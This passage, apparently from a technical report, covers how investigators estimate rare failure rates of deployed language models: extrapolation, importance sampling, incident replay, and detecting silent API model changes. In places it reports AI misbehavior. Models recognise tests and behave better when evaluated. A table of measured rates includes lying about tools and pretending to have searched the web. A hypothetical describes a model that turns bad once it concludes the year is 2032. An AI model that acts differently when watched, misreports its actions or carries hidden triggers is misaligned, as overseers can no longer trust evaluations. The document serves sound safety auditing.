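The method's average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, though 72 percent of its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimates in 72 percent of cases.

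The most relevant test for an outsider used only sampled text. Jones and colleagues sent 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled 100 replies to each, and counted the replies that contained a keyword specific to the substance. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The failures in this test were much more common, so the low error isn't evidence that sampling beats log-probabilities. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

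With sampling, the method works only on systems that already fail occasionally. If an input produces no failure in 100 replies, its estimated probability is zero and it has no usable score. The fit needs about ten inputs with at least one failure. When Jones and colleagues found fewer than ten, they increased the number of replies to 500 per request. An investigator who sees no failures on any of 1,000 inputs cannot make the fit.

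Choosing the highest counts also favors inputs whose counts are high by chance. If all 1,000 inputs have the same 1 percent failure probability and the investigator samples 100 replies to each, about 18 inputs will show four or more failures. The method would fit its line to the top ten and forecast even higher failure probabilities, although every input's true probability is 1 percent. Sampling the top inputs again and using only the new counts would expose the problem. This is affordable because only the highest values enter the fit. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping inputs that are unlikely to reach the top ten.

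The forecasts also assume that test inputs and later inputs come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt. For an incident, the test inputs should be real requests from the deployer's records. The investigator can then check the forecast against the incident. If the forecast failure probability for the worst of a million requests is 0.065, but the customer's request fails in 9 out of 10 runs, that request probably doesn't follow the pattern the method fitted.

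### Triggers that no sample comes near

All of these methods depend on milder cases that point towards the failure, but some failures have no such cases. Suppose the shop imported old orders from another database without their purchase dates, and the assistant approves every refund request for an imported order. One request in 100,000 concerns such an order, and all other requests have a negligible failure probability. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of containing no imported order. In that case, the investigator would get the same measurements from the faulty system as from a sound one, so any formula would give the same forecast for both.

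Extrapolation fails here because the inputs that trigger the fault form a separate group beyond the tail that the method measured. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and a close fit to the ten highest scores doesn't rule this out. Subset simulation fails because the date is either missing or present, so the risk doesn't rise gradually as requests come to resemble one about an imported order.

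Splitting has the same weakness within a single input, even though its estimates are correct on average. Suppose one reply in a million begins with an unusual phrase, with no earlier sign, and those replies always fail. With 10,000 partial replies per run, 99 percent of runs will miss the phrase and return zero. Most of the rest will find it once and return about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

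Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoothly varying substitute score for properties that are zero in almost every reply. This helps if the investigator can guess what leads to the failure. For the imported orders, a useful score would have to measure how incomplete the order record is, and an investigator who thought of that could test a request with no date directly.

Without such a guess, investigators who see no failures in n randomly chosen requests can set only one upper limit on the failure rate that holds whatever causes the failure, which is 3/n. To forecast a much lower rate, they have to assume that no hidden trigger exists.

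After an incident, the investigator has at least one input that may contain the trigger. They can rerun it, then change one detail at a time until the failure disappears. If requests with a missing date fail in 90 percent of runs, and one request in 100,000 in the shop's records has no date, this fault alone causes about 9 failures per million requests. The investigator can estimate the failure rate with a few dozen runs, but only the shop can query its database to find how often the date is missing.

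## Checking that the sampled system is the one that failed

A confidence interval describes the system that produced the samples, which may not be the one that failed. If the provider replaced the model after the incident, 3,000 runs without a failure put the new version's failure probability below 1 in 1,000, but the old version's remains unknown no matter how many more times investigators run the new one.

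### How the system can change

A provider can start serving a different model under the same name. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which is twice the size. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls the switch silent, although Together AI had announced it publicly. Anyone who used the old name in February to replay an earlier incident would have got normal-looking answers from the wrong model.

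Routing can change the failure probability even if the model stays the same. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the share at about 0.8 percent at first. The share grew after a load-balancing change on 29 August, and InfoQ (2025) reports that it reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Suppose the refund assistant had run on this model and failed on 1 in 80 misrouted requests but on no others. Its overall failure probability would have been 1 in 10,000 in early August, 1 in 500 in the worst hour, and zero after the fix.

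Two other faults in the same weeks came from Anthropic's hardware and software. A misconfiguration on one type of chip corrupted the output of three models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A developer who ran the weights on other hardware to compute a failure probability could have missed both.

Companies also change the product around the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its quality had dropped. Anthropic traced the problem to three changes:

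- **Reasoning effort:** Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March and restored it on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.
- **Caching:** an update on 26 March introduced a bug that appeared only in stale sessions. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- **System prompt:** on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write less. Together with other prompt changes it made the code worse, so the company removed it four days later.

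None of these faults affected the API, so an investigator sampling the same models through it would have tested a system without them. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the faults at first either. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds and that the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality.

A change to a filter or tool may also make the failure disappear from new samples, even if the model is unchanged. For example, the provider might tighten a filter after an incident, or the shop might repair its order lookup.

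### What a replay needs

For a replay to count as a measurement of the system that failed, someone must have recorded the following at the time:

| Record | Who usually has it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, provider and time of the request | Deployer | The investigator samples a successor or another company's copy |
| Everything the model read, including system prompts, history, documents and tool descriptions | Deployer, and the provider for any prompt it adds | The replay measures a different input |
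| Temperature, top_p, reasoning effort and token limit | Deployer, and the provider for defaults | The right model gives the wrong probabilities |
| Earlier reasoning, in encrypted form | Deployer, if it saved it | The model continues without part of its context |
| Tool results, and the files and databases as they were | Deployer | An agent faces a different situation |
| Filter versions and decisions | Whoever runs the filter | The estimate covers the model but not the product |
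| The server and software build that handled the request | Provider | The replay misses a fault on some of the servers |

Investigators can work around some missing information. If the temperature is missing, they can sample at each plausible value and report the range of estimated failure probabilities. But for a rare failure like the refund assistant's, that range may span several orders of magnitude, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The deployer can't record which server handled a request, but it can save the request's identifier and ask the provider to look up the server.

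Agents require the most records to reproduce. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much these records help. At OpenAI, they replayed coding tasks from the company's staff and had a second model simulate the tools' responses. Another model then compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly in 11.6 percent of pairs when the simulator had no extra records. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. The original run helped partly because it preserved temporary faults such as lost connections, which often lead to misbehavior.

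### Detecting changes with log-probabilities

Outsiders can often detect unannounced changes to a model. The cheapest method is log-probability tracking, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested on open models and commercial APIs in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and save the top-k log-probabilities. These values vary slightly between identical calls, so the researchers take several readings in each period and compare the averages across periods. If a token is missing from a reading, they assign it the lowest log-probability in that reading.

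Let aᵢ be the average log-probability of token i in the first period and bᵢ its average in the second. For n tokens, the difference between the periods is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To check whether S could be noise, they shuffle the readings between the two periods many times and recalculate S each time. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. An arbitrary letter works because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities after almost any input.

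Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, some with only a single step of extra training. The chance that a changed model got a higher S than an unchanged one was 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Taking one reading of GPT-4.1 every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, but each test used ten readings per period, so a change would take about ten hours to detect. Taking ten readings every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

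They also checked 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. The true number is uncertain, partly because two of the four providers that the paper names as contacted didn't reply and the other two wouldn't share details. If changes occur at random at this rate, an endpoint has about a 19 percent chance of changing at least once in the three months after an incident. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on their rate at 0.43 per endpoint per year. But the researchers counted only very large jumps, so smaller changes may have gone unnoticed.

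### Detecting changes from text alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without log-probabilities by using border inputs, on which the model's two most likely tokens are nearly tied. If g is the gap between their logits and T is the temperature, the first token's probability, ignoring all others, is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T))

At a temperature of 0.01, moving g from 0 to 0.01 raises P from 0.5 to 0.73, but at a temperature of 1 it raises P only to 0.5025. A tied input sampled at low temperature therefore makes a tiny change in the model visible in its text. If one token is clearly ahead, a small shift has no visible effect at that temperature, because the model still outputs that token every time.

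In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and small differences between calls make them fairly common. The researchers send thousands of one-token inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose outputs vary. They sample five of these 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three new samples per input and compares the token frequencies with the reference. After a change, an input usually returns the same token every time. Using five inputs reduces false alarms. If nothing has changed and the ties are even, all three samples agree a quarter of the time on one input, but this happens on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

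| Method | What the API must return | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Top-k log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 for one reading an hour, about $1.40 for ten |
| Border inputs | Text at very low temperature | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Best earlier text-only method | Text | 0.88 | $67 |

The first score comes from five models and the other two from nine, so the small differences mean little. With ten readings an hour, log-probabilities make detection about 1.5 times cheaper. The headline costs give a factor of 16, but the $2.20 pays for a complete test every hour.

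A bigger advantage of log-probability tracking is that it can use any input at any temperature, while border inputs require a temperature near zero and a visible first token. The researchers found at least one border input on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. Hidden reasoning made the search impossible on two others. Neither method works as designed on GPT-6.2 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities and has a fixed temperature.

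An investigator could still compare ordinary samples, but would need many more of them than log-probability readings. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 50 to 55 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the investigator needs about 1,600 samples from before the update and as many from after. The same update raises the token's log-probability by 0.095, which a few readings could reveal if the noise is small.

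In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to detect eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's replacement of Mistral-7B, which the company's changelog confirms.

Both methods can miss changes that matter. They test the model behind the API, so they wouldn't have detected the Claude Code faults. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, an hourly test request would have reached one of Anthropic's wrong servers about once every five days. A provider could also recognise the test inputs and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model. An alarm doesn't show whether the failure probability changed, because a new software build can shift the readings just as a new model can.

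### When nobody sampled the system before

Log-probability tracking and border inputs both compare new samples with old ones. If nobody sampled the system before the incident, neither method can prove that today's version is the one that failed. If sampling began the day after the incident, stable results suggest only that the system hasn't changed since that day. Even with earlier samples, failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that two versions are identical.

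Someone else may have the missing samples. Chauvin is still monitoring many APIs and plans to publish live results. A company that routinely saves log-probabilities could resend old requests and compare the new values with the saved ones. For an open-weight model, an investigator can run the published weights and compare their output with the API's, although this wouldn't show which version the provider was serving on the day of the incident.

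Ordinary logs can reveal larger changes. During the Claude Code problems, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved session files and found that the agent had started doing less research before editing code. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report. Comparing logs is also less conclusive than repeating the same test inputs, because users may have given the agent different tasks over time.

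### How well replayed conversations predict real use

To estimate the failure rate in use, an investigator needs many realistic conversations, not just a faithful replay of one incident. Williams and colleagues took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies and, after the newer model's release, in its replies to users.

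The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and made forecasts for the last three. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | Predicted | Observed | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
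| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The forecast for calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web) was 21 times too low. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, but it came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

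These comparisons test the replay rather than the grader. The same grader produces both rates, so neither would include a type of misbehavior that it consistently misses.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. To separate the causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. They concluded that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. They suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the version that served real users. OpenAI's replay environment caused these errors even though the company had its own model and logs, so an outsider who has the right model name and prompt can't assume that a replay gives the right rate.

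Rates also varied while the model's name stayed the same. In the median category, they varied more within one deployment than between successive models. Changes in the system prompt may explain part of this, so an investigator should match the week of the incident as well as the model.

The realistic conversations came from private traffic, which outsiders don't have, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With an error of that size, an outsider can still roughly estimate how common a failure is in general chat. But WildChat probably contains few conversations like those with a shop's refund assistant, and the researchers didn't test whether public data can predict how agents behave.

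### When the model recognises a test

Invented test cases can bias the estimate because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails with its true probability p in the rest, the measured failure probability is (1 − a) × p. At a = 0.9, the estimate is ten times too low, and more runs won't correct it. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test for behavior such as deception.

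When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. These percentages don't measure how often recognising a test changed the model's behavior. In alignment evaluations, the model's reasoning included mentions of being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. Replayed conversations were much closer to real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure.

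An investigator can avoid most of the risk that the model recognizes a test by resending the customer's original message. Sending it 3,000 times doesn't by itself alert the model, because each run has no record of the others. The risk grows if the investigator edits the message or replaces the shop's tools, since a customer called "Test User" or an order numbered 12345 could be enough to reveal the test. To check for such clues, the investigator can mix the edited conversations with real ones from the shop's records and ask a separate model to pick out the tests.

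## Precision lost compared with access to the weights

Even with the right system and the right input, an investigator without the weights gets a less precise answer than one who has them. The size of the gap depends on which probability the investigation needs.

Outsiders lose the most precision when estimating the probability of an exact transcript. Someone with the weights can compute the probability of a 200-token reply in one forward pass. If that probability is 4 × 10⁻²⁰, an outsider who can only sample replies and count matches would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ runs to expect a single copy. After 3,000 runs without one, the outsider can say only that the probability is below 1 in 1,000. With an API that accepts both logit bias and supplied prefixes, the outsider would need about 80,000 one-token calls, 400 for each token. But independent errors of 10 percent in each of the 200 factors would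 compound to an error of about a factor of four in the product.

For a failure that one token decides, the gap can disappear. The table gives the calls needed for a relative error of about 10 percent:

| Access | Failure probability 1 in 10,000 | Failure probability 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| All log-probabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Top-k log-probabilities, token on the list | 1 | 1 |
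| Top-k log-probabilities, token missing, bias affects the reported values | 1 or 2, plus a trial call or two | 1 or 2, plus a trial call or two |
| Text with logit bias, temperature 0 | about 12 | about 12 |
| Text with logit bias, temperature 1 | about 400, plus trial calls | about 400, plus trial calls |
| Text only | about 1 million | about 100 million |

The jump comes in the last row, so for this kind of failure, losing logit bias sets an investigator back far more than losing the weights. These figures apply only if nothing random happens before the deciding token. If a hidden chain of thought comes first and a few chains account for most of the risk, even someone with the weights may need thousands of runs.

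### Importance sampling

Many failures have no deciding token. Suppose the refund assistant writes free text and can promise a refund in thousands of ways. Nobody can add up all their probabilities, so even the developer has to sample. But the developer can use importance sampling, which means sampling from a different model that fails often and correcting for the difference between the two models.

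Let P(y) be the probability that the original model writes reply y, and Q(y) the probability that an altered copy writes it. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) doesn't change the failure probability:

p = Σ P(y) = Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y), summed over all y in F

The right-hand side is an average over the altered copy's replies, in which a safe reply counts as zero and a failing reply counts as w(y) = P(y)/Q(y). This weight is called the likelihood ratio. With n replies from the altered copy, the estimate is

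p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ), summed over the replies that fail

It is right on average as long as the altered copy can produce every failing reply that the original can.

Suppose the original assistant fails once in 10,000 replies and the altered copy fails half the time, with every failing reply 5,000 times more likely than before. An investigator who samples 100 replies from the copy sees about 50 failures and counts each as 1/5,000 of a failure to correct for the alteration. The estimated failure rate is therefore (50/5,000)/100, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of 10 percent. Plain sampling from the original assistant would need a million replies to be as precise.

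Real altered copies are less even. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts:

ε² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the altered copy's replies that fail, and D measures how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of different failing replies. If P_F(y) and Q_F(y) are the probabilities of reply y among failing replies only, then D = Σ P_F(y)²/Q_F(y) − 1, which is zero when the copy raises the probability of every failing reply by the same factor.

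A large D is dangerous because the sample may not reveal it. Suppose the assistant can fail in two ways: it approves the refund outright with probability 0.00001 and promises store credit with probability 0.00009. The altered copy approves outright half the time but promises store credit in only 9 replies out of 10,000. If the investigator samples 100 replies from the copy, there is a 91 percent chance that none promises store credit, and the estimate is then about ten times too low. Most of the remaining samples contain one such promise, which has a weight of 0.1 and makes the estimate about ten times too high. In a sample with no promise of store credit, all the failures have the same weight, so the calculated error is only 10 percent. By the formula, the investigator needs about 90,000 replies to actually reduce the error to 10 percent.

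Long replies make this worse, because w(y) is a product with one factor P/Q for each token. If every sampled reply fails, and each factor varies independently around its average by a relative amount c, a reply of L tokens requires

n = [(1 + c²)^L − 1]/ε²

A relative error of 10 percent requires about 630 samples when c = 0.1 and replies are 200 tokens long. When c = 0.3, it requires 3 billion samples for 200-token replies but only 460 for 20-token replies. The altered copy therefore has to stay close to the original at almost every token while failing much more often overall.

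Someone with text-only access can make failures more common by rewording the prompt, but can't weight them. The API returns a reply y without Q(y), the probability of sampling it, or P(y), its probability under the original prompt. Estimating either by counting copies of y is hopeless for the same reason as counting copies of the transcript. Sampling from an open model instead would supply Q(y), but not P(y). OpenAI's old echo option, which returned the probability of any supplied text, would have supplied P(y).

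### What altered models have achieved

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the harmful requests described earlier. They changed each model's internal activations while it wrote, which made harmful answers more common. They then moved the altered model back towards the original, partly by blending the two models' probabilities and partly by letting the original finish replies the altered one had begun. They chose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests, and used one altered model for all the requests to each target model.

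The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues also report estimating probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. In a second test, on 20 questions that invite flattery of the user and 20 that invite made-up facts, importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped most with flattery, which was rarer.

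These savings are smaller than the ideal. If 500 replies are as informative as 10,000 plain runs, a 20-fold saving, a 1-in-10,000 failure would appear once on average in that many plain runs. The relative error would be about 100 percent, which is enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million but not from 1 in 20,000. Reducing the error to 10 percent would take 50,000 replies at the same rate of saving.

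The comparison is also weakest for rare failures, where it matters most. At 1 in 10,000, the reference value is based on about one failure. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no failure, so a request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 was included only if a failure happened to appear, which made its reference value at least ten times too high. For one request to Phi-4, they report an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹². That is too small to check by counting failures, and it could just as easily come from a sample that missed the main route to failure, like store credit in the example.

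Importance sampling also helps investigators extrapolate from some inputs to others. Jones and colleagues' method needs about ten inputs that each produce at least one failure, whereas importance sampling can give a positive estimate for inputs that produce none in a few hundred plain runs. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same 309 requests. Predicting the worst case among unfamiliar requests would be harder.

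Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer failures, though the failures were simpler and the models smaller. Their method retrains a copy of the model in rounds. In each round, the copy writes 128 replies, and the program adjusts the copy's weights to raise a stand-in score, such as the average log-probability of a forbidden word. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program strengthens this penalty when the likelihood ratios become too uneven. Unlike the method by Angell and colleagues, this one needs no examples of the failure to start. After 300 rounds, the program stops training and draws new replies for the estimate.

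One set of tests estimated how often GPT-2 uses a particular rare word within 50 tokens. For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method tested needed about 1,100 replies to put 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needed about 92 million replies. The method used about 950 times less compute, including the compute for training.

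The advantage shrinks or reverses for more common failures. In another test, three words had to appear in a given order within ten tokens:

| Probability | Plain runs | Replies after training | Total computing compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times more |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times less |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times less |
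| 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times less |

All rows are for accuracy within a factor of ten. For a failure as common as the refund assistant's, training the copy would use more resources than it saves, unless the investigator wanted a much tighter estimate. The method also did worse when the three words could appear in any order, because the copy had to cover every order. Single-word tests at the same length took about four times as many replies on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2, which is about one-twentieth the size.

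A stand-in score that misses one route to failure can leave that route out of the sample. Yang and colleagues monitor how even the likelihood ratios are, but acknowledge that this can't reveal routes the copy never takes. For one word with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were scattered and mostly too low. Dorman and colleagues' rival method, which rewrites finished replies, found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. It had 38 percent more computing than a 128-reply estimate needed, including training.

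Yang and colleagues could check such small numbers only because the failures were so simple. For a single word, they added up its next-token probabilities along ordinary replies, counting only positions before the word first appeared. This method, a form of conditional averaging, had a relative error of about 1 percent even for the rarest words. Someone with all log-probabilities could use it instead of the altered copy. Importance sampling is more useful for failures like harmful advice, which no list of words defines, but nobody has reliable reference values for those failures.

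### Rare failures across many inputs

Research on estimating very small probabilities in language models began in 2024, when Wu and Hilton asked how often a model chooses a particular token when only the input is random. They used three transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial input, such as strings of random English words or pieces of code. For each kind, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

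Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs, choosing tokens that make the target output more likely and then reweighting the results to correct for that choice. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, took the model's activations just before the output layer for n inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial cases, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these cases that produce the target. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

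Importance sampling came out ahead, followed by the decomposition, and both beat plain sampling. But that ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss was

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton used the known true values of other tokens to fit a correction to each method's output. The correction turned zeros into small positive numbers.

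A real investigator has no true values to fit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, therefore repeated the comparison without the correction, using a loss that stays finite at zero:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + s)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant s prevents division by zero. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive about the same penalty, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily. With α = 2 and s = 0, the formula is the loss Wu and Hilton used.

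Without the correction, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the inputs it sampled triggered them. The best method now depended on α. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, a new method that applies splitting to activations did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a product might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side, but a court trying to determine how likely one failure was would have less reason to.

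The re-evaluation also has limits. When the true probability is 1 in a billion, the measured value rests on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs, so its relative error is about 48 percent. The new method may also count activations that no actual text would produce. The tests still covered only models with at most four layers and inputs of unrelated tokens, which are unlike a customer's message to a commercial assistant.

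### Whether black-box methods can be enough

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argues that methods which only run a model on inputs can't solve the general problem. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they give it, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and recognise a test. Someone who can read the model's internals might find the part that checks the date without having to produce a convincing article from 2032.

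Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives another example, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. A hash function turns any input into a string of digits that looks random, and it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The probability that the hash begins with 40 zeros in binary, for example, is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in a trillion.

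These examples show a limit to searching for failures, but not that reading the internals overcomes it. Treating a hash as random works only if the model has no special case for some input, and finding such cases was the original problem. Hilton himself says that black-box methods currently lead. The Alignment Research Center, where he works, acknowledges that its tests covered single tokens, while the behavior people worry about probably involves long texts or actions in the world. Nobody has shown that estimates from internals work for a large commercial model, let alone for an agent that makes a hundred tool calls. The clearest recent progress is on networks with random weights, for which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* cites 2026 work that beat sampling in some cases.

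Hilton counts importance sampling as black-box because it searches for inputs, but his team's versions need the weights to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each input token would affect the output. His comparison, in which black-box methods lead, is therefore between two uses of full access. It doesn't show that someone with a commercial API would do as well.

Hilton's argument applies mainly to the failure rate in use, since any sample of inputs can miss a trigger. It is weaker after an incident, when the investigator already has an input that led to the failure. If the investigator can run the same system on that input enough times, counting the failures will give an accurate estimate of their probability, whatever the model's internals look like.

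### Losses that the weights don't repair

Access to the model's weights doesn't make a judge more accurate, so failures that the judge misses stay hidden with or without it. Importance sampling can also turn one false alarm into a large error. If the altered copy fails half the time, its safe replies have an importance weight of about 2, because the original model writes them about twice as often. In a sample of 500 replies, wrongly flagging one of them adds 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 40 times the refund assistant's true failure probability. Such errors are easy to find by reading the flagged replies with the largest importance weights first, since a reply with a weight near 2 is one the original model writes often.

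Access to the weights also can't recover missing input. If the shop kept only the customer's last message, the developer can compute exact probabilities for that message alone, but not for the full conversation. The same problem arises if a tool timeout or retrieved document wasn't recorded. Rewording a request can change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate with a relative error of 10 percent on the wrong input could be far off for the real conversation. A count of 40 failures in 1,000 runs on the full recorded conversation would be better evidence.

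The weights also contain no information about filters, routing faults or errors on particular servers. But they do let investigators measure rare failures more efficiently, through scoring, reweighting and restarts. A developer with saved versions can also run a model that the public API no longer offers, although this depends on archiving as much as on access.

### Between an API and the weights

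Investigators could get much of this precision without taking possession of the weights. A provider has at least three ways to help:

| Arrangement | What the investigator can estimate | What the investigator has to trust or check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider scores texts that the investigator names | Probabilities of exact texts and deciding tokens; short failures with many wordings | That the scores come from the right model and settings |
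| The provider runs an agreed sampling plan | Common failures by counting, rarer ones with altered models | That the provider follows the plan and returns every result |
| The investigator's programs run beside the weights in a secure environment | Everything that depends on the weights | That the environment contains the system that failed |

Scoring is the least demanding option for the provider, which runs one pass per text and reveals one number for each. It also allows some importance sampling. The investigator could draw failing replies from an altered open model, for which Q(y) is known, and ask the provider for P(y). Two unrelated models differ much more at each token than a model and its altered copy, so this is likely to work only for short replies. For a reasoning model, the provider would also have to average over hidden chains of thought, which scoring the visible answer doesn't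 do.

The investigator can test the provider's scores on common outputs. If the provider gives some harmless first word a probability of 0.30, then 1,000 ordinary API calls should produce it in about 30 percent of replies, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Many such checks, included without identifying them to the provider, would expose a wrong model or temperature. They wouldn't detect a provider that misreported only rare failures, but counting failures can catch large understatements. If the provider claims 1 in a million and the truth is 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 runs have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure, which would be strong evidence against the claim. At the prices used earlier, those runs cost $720.

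Before anyone sees a result, a sampling plan should fix the input, the settings, the model version, the number of runs, which replies count as failures, and when to stop. The provider then returns all the replies, including the safe ones, and the investigator judges them. This suits retired models, which the provider may be able to restore, and agents, whose runs it may be able to restart from the middle of their reasoning.

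If the plan uses an altered copy, the provider should return each reply's probability under the original, P, and under the copy, Q. Over all replies, both safe and failing, the ratios P/Q should average about 1, because Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = Σ P(y) = 1. An average far from 1 suggests a mistake or too small a sample. This check can't show that the copy covered every route to failure. In the store-credit example, the missing route has a probability of only 0.00009 under the original, so leaving it out hardly changes the average.

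A secure environment gives the investigator the most freedom. Programs run on the provider's machines, and only agreed results leave. The investigator can build altered copies, read activations and try another approach if the first fails. The provider has to supply staff and computing power, and contain any copy altered to produce harmful output. The investigator still needs proof that the loaded model is the one from the incident. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, recorded before the incident, would identify the file. Without one, the investigator could compare the model's log-probabilities with any that the deployer saved at the time.

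### What authorities and auditors can demand

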